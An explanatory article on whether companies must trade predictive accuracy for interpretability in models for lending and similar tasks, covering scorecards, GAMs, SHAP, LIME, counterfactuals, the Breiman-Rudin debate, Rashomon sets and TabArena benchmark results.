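# Accuracy or interpretability: what companies want from their predictive models

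## What do accuracy, interpretability and explanation mean in a company's models?

A predictive model is a formula or program that uses the known facts of a case to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying. Companies use these models to approve loans, flag suspicious card payments, set prices and decide how much stock to order. A lender might choose between a scorecard and a gradient-boosted model. The scorecard is a table of points that fits on a page, and a loan officer can use it to find every reason for a decision. The gradient-boosted model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and nobody can follow the whole sum. The lender may hope that the gradient-boosted model will separate good borrowers from bad ones more accurately, but may fear that it won't be able to check the model or justify its results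 to a customer.

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the claim that choosing a more interpretable model reduces predictive accuracy. Researchers dispute whether this is true.

### Training, testing and AUC

Most of these models learn from tables with one row for each past case and one column for each fact about it. In the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), for example, staff built a scoring model from the credit records of 301,536 Americans, with 312 ready-made columns such as the age of a person's oldest account. The columns described each person in June 2003, and the outcome was whether the person ran into payment problems over the next 18 months. The facts must predate the outcome because a lender can only use what it will have on the day of the decision.

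Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its estimates closely fit the recorded outcomes. Defaults are rare, so lenders struggle to collect enough examples, and the Federal Reserve cites a traditional rule of thumb of at least 1,500 bad accounts. A flexible model can also fit its training records too well, reproducing chance patterns among those borrowers and predicting badly for new ones. The World Bank's *Credit Scoring Approaches Guidelines* (2019) calls this overfitting. To guard against it, developers train the model on some of the records and measure its accuracy only on the rest.

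The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right, but it works poorly when one outcome is rare. If 3 borrowers in 100 default, a rule that predicts repayment for everybody is right 97% of the time but identifies no defaulters. Many studies therefore report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of defaulters that a model catches against the share of good borrowers that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for refusing a loan varies. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A random ranking gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

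Suppose a model assigned risks of 30% and 12% to two people who later defaulted, and 20%, 8% and 4% to three who repaid. That makes six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The model gave the defaulter the higher risk in five of them, all except the pair with the 12% defaulter and the 20% repayer, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so doubling all five would leave it unchanged but double the lender's estimate of its losses. A lender that sets interest rates from the estimates therefore has to check their level separately.

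### Models that a person can read

An interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can read and follow. In lending the scorecard came first, in the credit departments of large stores and finance companies in the late 1950s. A common way to build one is logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots$$

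The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added together. The lender then rescales the weights into round numbers of points. On an invented scorecard, everyone starts with 500 points. An income between £20,000 and £40,000 adds 25 points, a higher income adds 45, and a missed payment in the past year takes off 60. The lender approves scores of 480 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment scores 465 and is refused. Anyone with the scorecard can see why, and that an income above £40,000 would have raised the score to 485 and won approval. The Federal Reserve points out that scoring lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, unlike the manual practice of rejecting an application at the first criterion it fails.

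A small decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions instead of by points. The first question might be whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year and, if so, the next might be whether their income is below £40,000. If both answers are yes, the application is refused. Each applicant follows one path through the tree, and that path is the reason for the decision. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the training algorithm picks, at each fork, the input and cut-off that leave the two resulting groups as unmixed as possible.

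The generalised additive model, or GAM, is less familiar outside statistics. It replaces each weight in the logistic formula with a curve:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome (for a loan, the probability of default) and $g$ converts it to a scale such as log-odds. Each curve $f$ depends on a single input, so a person can plot it and see what that input contributes at every value. Model builders usually shift the curves so that each averages zero across the population, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) notes, and a point above zero then means a higher estimate than average. To make a prediction, a person looks up each input's value on its curve and adds the results. In a worked example from *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), the reader finds −0.36 on the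 first curve and +0.13 on the second, then adds the starting constant and a term for the two inputs together. The total converts to a probability below 0.5, so the model predicts "no".

A curve can capture patterns that a single weight cannot, such as a risk that falls with age and then rises again. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, tested interpretable models on records of telecom customers who stayed or left. They measured an AUC of 0.804 for logistic regression and 0.851 for their own GAM, the explainable boosting machine. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of one customer who left and one who stayed, the GAM correctly gave the leaver the higher risk in about 47 more pairs than logistic regression did.

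Even a scorecard or linear model is hard to understand if it is too large, as a scorecard with a thousand lines would be. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note that a person may inspect every weight in a linear model with hundreds of inputs and still not understand the prediction. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, cite research that people can understand only about seven rules. Model builders who want a readable model therefore also cut its inputs. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes models of US consumer loans with only 10 inputs, 88.5% fewer than the black-box model used for comparison.

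In a gradient-boosted model, a person can't look up the effect of an input in any one place. If a model has 500 trees of four questions each, a person can read any single tree, but an applicant passes through 2,000 questions, and the prediction is the sum of 500 small numbers. Income may appear in 300 of the trees, each time with a different cut-off and alongside other inputs, so the effect of an extra £1,000 depends on everything else in the application. The explainable boosting machine also uses boosting, but Nori and colleagues keep it readable by letting each training step use one input at a time, so that all the steps involving income add up to one income curve. They add joint terms only for selected pairs of inputs, and a person can still plot a pair.

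A neural network is also hard to interpret because, after a few layers, no single number in it represents an input such as income. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer, which has its own weights.

In an example on the Bank of England's staff blog, Jung and Bracke (2019) plotted how much the interest rate changed each borrower's predicted default risk in models trained on 6 million UK mortgages. The points for a simple linear model fell on a straight line, but those for the machine-learning model were so scattered that nobody could describe the effect of a higher rate in one sentence.

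Models of this sort are called black boxes because they are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. The term also covers models whose workings are secret. Even a simple scorecard, for example, is a black box to the bank that rents it if the vendor will not disclose the points it assigns to each factor.

### Explanations added afterwards

A company with a black-box model can try to give reasons for its outputs by applying a separate method after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Explainability is the broader property of being able to give reasons for a model's outputs, either by reading an interpretable model or by explaining a black box afterwards. Usage varies a good deal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for how a model works inside and "explainability" for why it produced an output, and they note that the US standards institute NIST uses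 the two terms the other way round.

Post-hoc explanations raise the problem of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Readable models do not have this problem because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". To explain a complex model, people have to use a simpler approximation of it.

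Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, divides one prediction among the inputs. It starts from the average prediction, which is what the model would give for an applicant the lender knew nothing about. It then adds the applicant's actual inputs one at a time and records how far each moves the prediction. The order affects the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values, after a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

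In an invented example, a model predicts a default risk of 5% with no information about an applicant, 8% given only the applicant's income, 12% given only that the applicant missed a payment, and 20% given both.

| Order in which the inputs enter | Income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then missed payment | 8 − 5 = 3 points | 20 − 8 = 12 points |
| Missed payment, then income | 20 − 12 = 8 points | 12 − 5 = 7 points |
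| Average | 5.5 points | 9.5 points |

The two averages sum to 15 points, exactly the rise from 5% to 20%. Alone, low income would have added 3 points and the missed payment 7. The other 5 points arise only because the applicant has both, and SHAP splits them evenly. Low income's 5.5 points are therefore its fair share of a joint result. They do not predict what would happen if the applicant earned more, though even data scientists sometimes misread such charts that way.

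For any number of inputs the rule is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the full set of inputs, $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are available, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division satisfies three conditions at once: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more.

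The proof shows how to divide the prediction once the values of $v$ are known, but computing those values is harder. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have over a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, so in practice it can become infeasible as the number of inputs grows. SHAP software therefore often relies on approximations. One common approximation treats the inputs as independent, so the averages include people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old who has had a credit card for 25 years.

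LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. For a loan applicant, it generates thousands of slightly altered copies, such as one with a little more income or one fewer account, and runs each through the black box. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, which describes the model's behaviour near this applicant and may be quite wrong for someone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even near this applicant, no short linear formula will be faithful, although the software can measure how poor the fit is.

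Their best-known example also shows why a company might want explanations for a model that has already passed its test. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same patterns, so the test could not expose the fault.

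Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change to the inputs that would alter a decision, without describing how the model works. In an example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have agreed at £45,000. The researchers want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it and change the next one. To find a counterfactual for a black box, software tries altered versions of the applicant's data until the decision changes. The result depends on how the size of a change is measured, and there is no natural exchange rate between £1,000 of income and a year in the same job. Several counterfactuals are also usually true at once. The applicant with 465 points on the invented scorecard could change the decision by earning more than £40,000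 or by waiting until the missed payment is over a year old. The second option is probably more useful advice, and Wachter and colleagues accept that a range of realistic options may serve people better than the single nearest one.

SHAP and LIME are local methods, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. To get a global picture of the whole model, analysts often average thousands of local explanations. Jung and Bracke did this for the mortgage model and found that, with few exceptions, its main drivers were much the same as those of a simple model. The age of the mortgage was the strongest driver in both. But averages can hide large differences within the data. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), the research paper behind the blog post, reports that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans.

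The explanations these methods give can't be checked against a black box's "true reasons", because no independent record of those reasons exists. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this as a limitation of the methods, along with instability, meaning that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. A GAM avoids the first problem because its curves show the actual contributions it adds up to make a prediction.

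### Who asks what of a model

At least six groups of people have a stake in a lender's model, and they do not ask the same thing of it.

| Person | Connection to the model | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder | A data scientist or machine-learning engineer who trains and maintains it | Which patterns has the model picked up, and do any of them come from faults in the data? |
| Business user | An employee who acts on its output, or answers for it, without having built it | Why this result for this case, and is it safe to follow? |
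| Validator | A specialist, independent of the builders, who checks it | Are the method and its assumptions sound, and where do they fail? |
| Executive | A senior manager or board member who is accountable for its use | What does the company gain, and what could go wrong? |
| Regulator | An official who supervises the company | Does the model comply with the law, and how would it behave in a crisis? |
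| Applicant | The person whose loan depends on it | Why did the lender refuse, and what would change the answer? |

Davis and colleagues tried to answer several of these questions for one set of home-equity credit data, and produced something different for each audience. Loan companies got SHAP and LIME explanations of every prediction, and regulators got stress tests under extreme scenarios. Applicants got counterfactuals, with limits to keep the advice practical, and these worked for 99% of the people in the test data. Data scientists got one or two simple rules that accounted for 70% to 72% of the cases.

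*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) describes business users as often comfortable with numbers but not specialists in AI. They need something they can put in a file note or use to answer a regulator. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan officer who used to work through credit scores, income statements and employment history in a fixed order. The officer now also receives a recommendation with a list of risk factors, and has to decide whether to follow, modify or override it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

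How much understanding is enough depends on who is asking and what the model is for. In the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, staff of the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority argue for this standard, which they call "sufficient interpretability". A rejected applicant may want only a counterfactual, but a validator can do little with a statement about one person.

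Managers and regulators both have reason to ask how a model will behave in conditions unlike those in its training records. Jung and Bracke consider this the hardest question to answer in full, and give the example of a mortgage rate of 10%, well outside the range in their chart. With a linear model, an analyst can extend the line and read off the prediction, which may be wrong but is at least known in advance. The machine-learning model has no line to extend, so the bank has to run such cases through it to see what it predicts.

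## Why would an interpretable model be less accurate?

Simple models usually predict less accurately than complex ones, as the statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He thought his profession cared too much about tidy formulas and too little about how well they predicted. Part of his evidence was that random forests, a method he had helped to develop, predicted better than single decision trees. A random forest builds perhaps 100 trees from the same data, with some randomness in how it builds each one, and uses their most common prediction as its answer.

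Breiman knew how useful a readable tree could be. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal trials. One fork picked out District N as slow, and on his way out he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. They made fewer errors than single trees on all ten of his data sets, including these four:

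| Data set | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

The gain varied widely. The forest removed nearly three-quarters of the errors on letters but only about 4% of those on diabetes, and predicting who will default is probably more like predicting who has diabetes than like recognising letters.

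Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the "Occam dilemma", after the principle that simpler is better, and advised people to pursue accuracy first and then try to understand the model. He also argued against choosing a model just because people can read it. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, a rule that predicted survival for everyone was wrong 20.6% of the time, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression and 12.3% for a random forest. He reasoned that if a model is barely more accurate than a blanket guess, people shouldn't rely much on its weights to understand the disease.

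### Hoadley's scorecards

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac (now FICO), wrote in a comment published alongside Breiman's paper that the company had long avoided having to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Its scorecards were more elaborate than the kind that fits on a page. In Hoadley's simplified example, analysts start with 24 raw inputs, the bill and payment for each month of a year. They turn these into about 100 meaningful quantities, such as how often a customer was more than two months late in the past six months. Then they use a small tree to split customers into about ten segments and build a scorecard for each. Clients insisted on models they could interpret, and sometimes the company had to wait for lawyers and regulators to approve one.

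Hoadley's most striking evidence was a model he called the Fat Scorecard. It had 162 weights and used 27 characteristics of each customer, compared with about 15 in a typical scorecard. On the test sample it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Hoadley tried adding interactions between inputs to the scorecard, but none improved it. He also had test samples from one, two and three years later, which is rare. The Fat Scorecard beat a thinner one on all of them, so its extra terms were not overfitting. The thinner scorecard was easier to read but less accurate. Hoadley gave no error rates, and he worked for a company that sold scorecards. He did not claim that the result would hold for every data set.

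Breiman called Fair Isaac's method "an exception" and maintained that accuracy is the priority in credit rating, while interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He described a computer scientist at a money management company who predicted share prices with large neural networks. To keep clients happy, the scientist fitted simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients those trees. Today the trees would count as a post-hoc explanation.

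The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has since taken Hoadley's side. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) points out that Breiman's simple models were linear formulas and trees from CART, an algorithm he had co-written in 1984. CART picks one fork at a time and does not search for the best tree overall. An accurate small tree may therefore exist even when CART produces a mediocre one, and modern software can often find a better tree within minutes. The statistician Bradley Efron had raised a related worry in his 2001 comment, that researchers can easily cheat without meaning to by choosing favourable examples or putting less effort into the old method than the new one. His warning applies equally to researchers who now favour interpretable models.

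### The DARPA chart

By the late 2010s, many researchers took the trade-off for granted. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that every recent review she knew of implied that it generally occurs. Her main example was a chart that DARPA, the US defence research agency, used when it announced its Explainable AI programme. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises across types of model. Rudin calls it "fictional" because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units.

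Rudin also objects that the chart treats data as fixed. In practice, people study a model's results, find mistakes in the data and train again, and a readable model makes those mistakes easier to find. She saw this when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse.

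### What a larger class of models guarantees

An invented chart doesn't prove the trade-off false, and in one limited sense it is a theorem. Let $L(f)$ be the share of all future cases that a model $f$ gets wrong. Let $F_1$ be a class of readable models, and let $F_2$ be a larger class that includes all of them. In an example from Semenova, Rudin and Parr's *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), $F_1$ holds scorecards with a few whole-number weights and $F_2$ holds all linear models. Then

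$$\min_{f\in F_2}L(f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in F_1}L(f)$$

because the best scorecard is itself a member of the larger class. Limiting a model builder to readable models can therefore never improve the best result available. But the inequality allows a tie. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, know of no proof that readable models must actually lose accuracy. They doubt that anyone could easily write one, because accuracy has a narrow definition and interpretability doesn't.

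The larger difficulty is that nobody gets to pick the best model in a class. $L$ depends on all future cases, and the model builder has only a sample of past ones. Write $\hat f$ for the model that training produces, $f^*$ for the best model in its class, and $L_{\min}$ for the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the same inputs. The avoidable error then has two parts:

$$L(\hat f)-L_{\min}=\underbrace{L(f^*)-L_{\min}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f^*)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

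The approximation part is the cost of a class that is too simple to match the real pattern. The estimation part is the cost of choosing from a limited sample, which may point to the wrong member of the class. A larger class reduces the first but usually increases the second. In this invented example, the better choice depends on how many past loans a lender has:

| | Scorecard | Gradient-boosted model |
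|---|---|---|
| Lowest error any rule could reach | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Approximation | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Estimation with 2,000 loans | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| **Total error with 2,000 loans** | **21.5%** | **22.2%** |
| Estimation with 200,000 loans | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| **Total error with 200,000 loans** | **21.1%** | **20.5%** |

A standard bound from learning theory shows where the estimation part comes from. Suppose a class contains $|F|$ models and the training sample has $n$ independent cases. With at least 95% probability, every model's training error is within

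$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of its true error. With 10,000 loans and a million possible scorecards, this margin is 3 percentage points. With $10^{100}$ possible models it is nearly 11 points, so a model that looks excellent in training may be much worse than it seems. With a million loans the margins shrink to 0.3 and 1.1 points. These are worst cases, and boosting software has ways of limiting overfitting, so real estimation errors are usually much smaller.

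In Breiman's hepatitis data, a smaller class of models was more accurate than a larger one. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4% of held-out patients when it used all 19 inputs and 15.7% when it used one well-chosen input. This is weak evidence, because there were few patients and Breiman picked that input after analysing all of them.

### Many good models

Breiman also supplied the idea that Rudin and her colleagues later used against his dilemma. He had noticed that very different models often predict about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, for example, and many of the resulting formulas may come within 1% of the best. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a class $F$ whose best member is $f^*$, the Rashomon set is

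$$\{f\in F: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. Since nobody can observe $L$, researchers usually compute the set from training error.

If many models are nearly as good as the best, some of them may be simple. Semenova and colleagues first work this out for an artificial case in their 2019 paper. Suppose a complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them are in the Rashomon set (the models nearly as good as the best), and someone forms a smaller class by drawing models from it at random. A draw of 526 models will include at least one good one with more than 99% probability. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the draw must include about 5,156 models to reach the same probability.

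Real scorecards aren't a random draw from all possible models, so the researchers instead assume that every complex model has a simple one close to it. They also assume that models that nearly agree have nearly equal errors. A large Rashomon set then implies that an accurate simple model exists. A company cannot check directly that this holds for future cases, but if several standard algorithms reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

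The same researchers tested model classes of increasing size on 52 public data sets. In every case the training error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models in the class shrank. So the simplest models did fit worse, but beyond a certain size extra complexity improved the fit only a little.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why so many real data sets have large Rashomon sets. Their answer is noise, by which they mean randomness in the outcome that the inputs can't predict. Two borrowers with identical records may end up differently because one of them loses a job. The argument has four steps:

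1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so a model with error rate $e$ has variance $e(1-e)$, which rises until $e$ reaches 50%. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and 20% of the outcomes then flip at random, its error rate rises to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance makes training error a poorer guide to true error, so the model builder is more likely to overfit.
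3. The model builder sees the gap on held-out data and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four data sets, the best depth for a decision tree fell.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are nearly as good as its best. Each extra level of a tree adds far more bad trees than good ones. The researchers proved this for trees under certain assumptions and found the same pattern in 19 data sets of trees and linear models.

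With so many good models available, the model builder may then find an even simpler one. In a separate test, the researchers considered only small decision trees and added noise to 12 data sets. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set (those nearly as accurate as the best tree) rose.

This makes it plausible that a lender can find an accurate scorecard, but it doesn't guarantee one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Their third step also applies to black boxes. The best number of trees in a boosted model also fell as noise increased, but a boosted model with fewer trees may still be unreadable. The researchers mostly count right and wrong predictions, whereas a lender that sets interest rates needs accurate probabilities.

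The choice of $\varepsilon$ also matters. Here a model counts as good if its accuracy is within one percentage point of the best, but for a lender that decides a million applications a year, one point means 10,000 more mistakes. A lender that size also has enough data to keep the estimation error small, so it may benefit from a black box even if the approximation gap is only half a point. The Rashomon argument is therefore a reason to expect a small trade-off on noisy data, but the size of that trade-off has to be measured on benchmarks.

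The argument fails for images and text, so it applies to a company that predicts defaults but not to one that reads scanned invoices. Rudin describes image and text problems as non-noisy, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Large neural networks can learn fine detail from such data without being misled by random outcomes, and they dominate both fields. The covering assumption also fails, because no short formula over a million pixels is nearly as accurate as a good network. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that the Rashomon effect is also generally large when the categories are far apart, even without noise. Having many good models therefore doesn't help if all of them are complex.

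### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In a 2018 paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Rudin argues that people should stop using black boxes with explanations for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. She reports that she has worked on many high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has never found one that required a complete black box.

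Rudin's central argument is that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, a company could throw away the black box and use the explanation. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and people can't tell which. An explanation can also predict the black box's outputs well while relying on different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

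People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin's alternative has three rules based on age, sex and past offences, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

The faithfulness argument is weaker against some explanations than others. A counterfactual such as "we would have approved you at £45,000" can be exactly true of a black box, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin objects that such statements don't help people combine the model with facts it lacks, but a statement can be incomplete and still be faithful. Imperfect explanations can also reveal serious faults, as LIME did when it showed that a text classifier relied on message headers. Rudin concedes that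 an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine.

Another reply is that interpretable models take more time and skill to build. Rudin agrees, and says that a black box is much easier to use when the data are clean and complete. Her own approach to finding short sets of rules is to minimise

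$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the model builder gives up as much as one percentage point of training accuracy to remove a rule. Removing it may not reduce accuracy on new cases if the rule only captured noise. Finding the best list is computationally hard, although CORELS, a program from Rudin's group, did it for the Florida data in under a minute. Someone also has to know the field well enough to decide what counts as readable, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. Her argument is convincing for bail or mortgages, but less so for a retailer that forecasts sales of 10,000 products, where each error costs little and the analysts may be the main expense.

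In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) objects that the Rashomon argument ignores other qualities, such as privacy and security. Adversaries can use explanations to copy a model or extract private data. Rudin had already responded to the related fear that people will game a transparent model, arguing that people raise a well-designed credit score by becoming better borrowers. Her reply doesn't apply to fraud detection, because a thief who learns the rules will avoid triggering them. A bank can still use a readable fraud model if it shows the rules only to its staff.

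Steinle also objects that the argument gives no guidance for cases where a black box is clearly more accurate. Rudin makes two relevant proposals. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under either rule, someone would have to measure the difference in accuracy before using it to justify a black box.

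### Is the choice ethical or factual?

Many philosophers of machine learning think that choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a value judgement, because either choice could harm people. A less accurate medical model may miss a disease, and an opaque one may prevent a doctor from noticing a mistake. But Grote and Buchholz argue that in many cases the choice depends on knowledge alone. They say a real trade-off exists only if it is impossible to have both accuracy and interpretability and neither is clearly better for the purpose.

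Companies don't always have to trade accuracy for interpretability. With structured data and meaningful inputs, they may get both, as in Rudin's examples. Some users don't need interpretability. Scientists treat the predictions of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, as hypotheses to test by experiment, so they should choose the most accurate model even if they can't follow it. Getting both is harder with medical images. Grote and Buchholz describe a neural network for mammograms that compares parts of each image with typical examples it has learned, and its accuracy comes close to the best. But they admit that calling it interpretable stretches the term, because the model is still a deep network.

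Their account suggests that it makes sense for a company to find out whether the conflict exists in its own data before debating what to sacrifice. If the conflict is real, the company still has to make a value judgement. For example, if a lender's best readable model would let through 200 more defaults a year than its black box, statistics can't settle whether giving applicants reasons they can check is worth the extra defaults.

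## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up in practice?

A good GAM is usually slightly less accurate than gradient boosting on the tables of loans, customers and sales that companies keep. The gap is larger with a new family of black-box models that has improved quickly since 2025. These are averages, and on many individual data sets an interpretable model loses no accuracy.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 public data sets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. A strict trade-off would mean that the more interpretable model is always less accurate, so a few GAMs that match the other models' accuracy are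 enough to refute it. GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on average.

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp used a stricter test, counting a model as readable only if it had a few rules or parameters, such as a small tree or a short linear formula. They used nearly 100 classification data sets from areas such as pricing, bankruptcy prediction and purchasing. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a readable model was no less accurate than a black box on almost 70% of them. It was less accurate on the other 30 or so, and a company can't know in advance which group its data belong to. The researchers therefore advise companies to build the simple model first, use it as a benchmark, and keep it if the black box is not significantly better.

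The statistician David Hand reached a similar result much earlier. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites his finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If predictive power means the improvement over guessing the same outcome for every case, Breiman's hepatitis data are a clear exception, because logistic regression achieved only 39% of the random forest's improvement.

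### The size of the gap

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reports how large the differences in accuracy are, which these studies leave open. The researchers reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial problems and tables with errors or leaks. Those kept include data on credit-card default, bankruptcy, customer churn and food delivery times. For most methods, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives on each data set. They chose among them by cross-validation, which means training on part of the training records, checking on the rest and rotating the parts.

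The TabArena benchmark included the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the GAM that Nori and colleagues built. EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try, which partly addresses Efron's worry that researchers put less effort into a rival's method. Several members of the TabArena team disclose that they have developed black-box models that are also in the benchmark.

For a yes-or-no outcome, Erickson and colleagues define a model's error as 1 minus its AUC. They then work out how much of that error the best method on the same data set would have removed:

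$$\text{improvability}=\frac{\text{error of this model}-\text{error of the best model}}{\text{error of this model}}$$

A model with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20. If the best model reaches 0.83, its error is 0.17, and the first model's improvability is 15%. Lower is better. The averages over all 51 data sets in June 2025 were:

| Method | Error that the best model would remove | Time to score 1,000 cases |
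|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 31.4% | 0.07 seconds |
| Random forest, tuned | 15.9% | 0.09 seconds |
| EBM, tuned | 15.0% | 0.02 seconds |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting), tuned | 7.8% | 0.08 seconds |
| RealMLP (neural networks), tuned and combined | 6.4% | 10.26 seconds |

The EBM did slightly better than the random forest, which Breiman had given an A+ for prediction, and CatBoost did better than both. Dividing (1 − 0.150) by (1 − 0.078) gives 0.92, so CatBoost's error was roughly 8% lower than the EBM's. By the same calculation, the EBM's error was about 19% lower than the linear model's. These conversions are approximate because they use averages of ratios. If a linear model had an AUC of 0.75, the EBM's would be about 0.80 and CatBoost's about 0.81 by these estimates.

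When companies lose accuracy with a traditional scorecard, it is probably mostly because the scorecard fits only straight lines and crude steps. They can recover much of that accuracy with a model that fits curves a person can still plot. A study that uses logistic regression to represent all interpretable models will therefore exaggerate the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

TabArena may also overstate how accurate an interpretable GAM can be. It tuned the EBM for accuracy alone, without checking whether the model had too many curves for a person to understand. It then averaged eight copies of the model, each trained on a different part of the data. A bank that limited the model to ten inputs and used a single copy might lose more than 8%.

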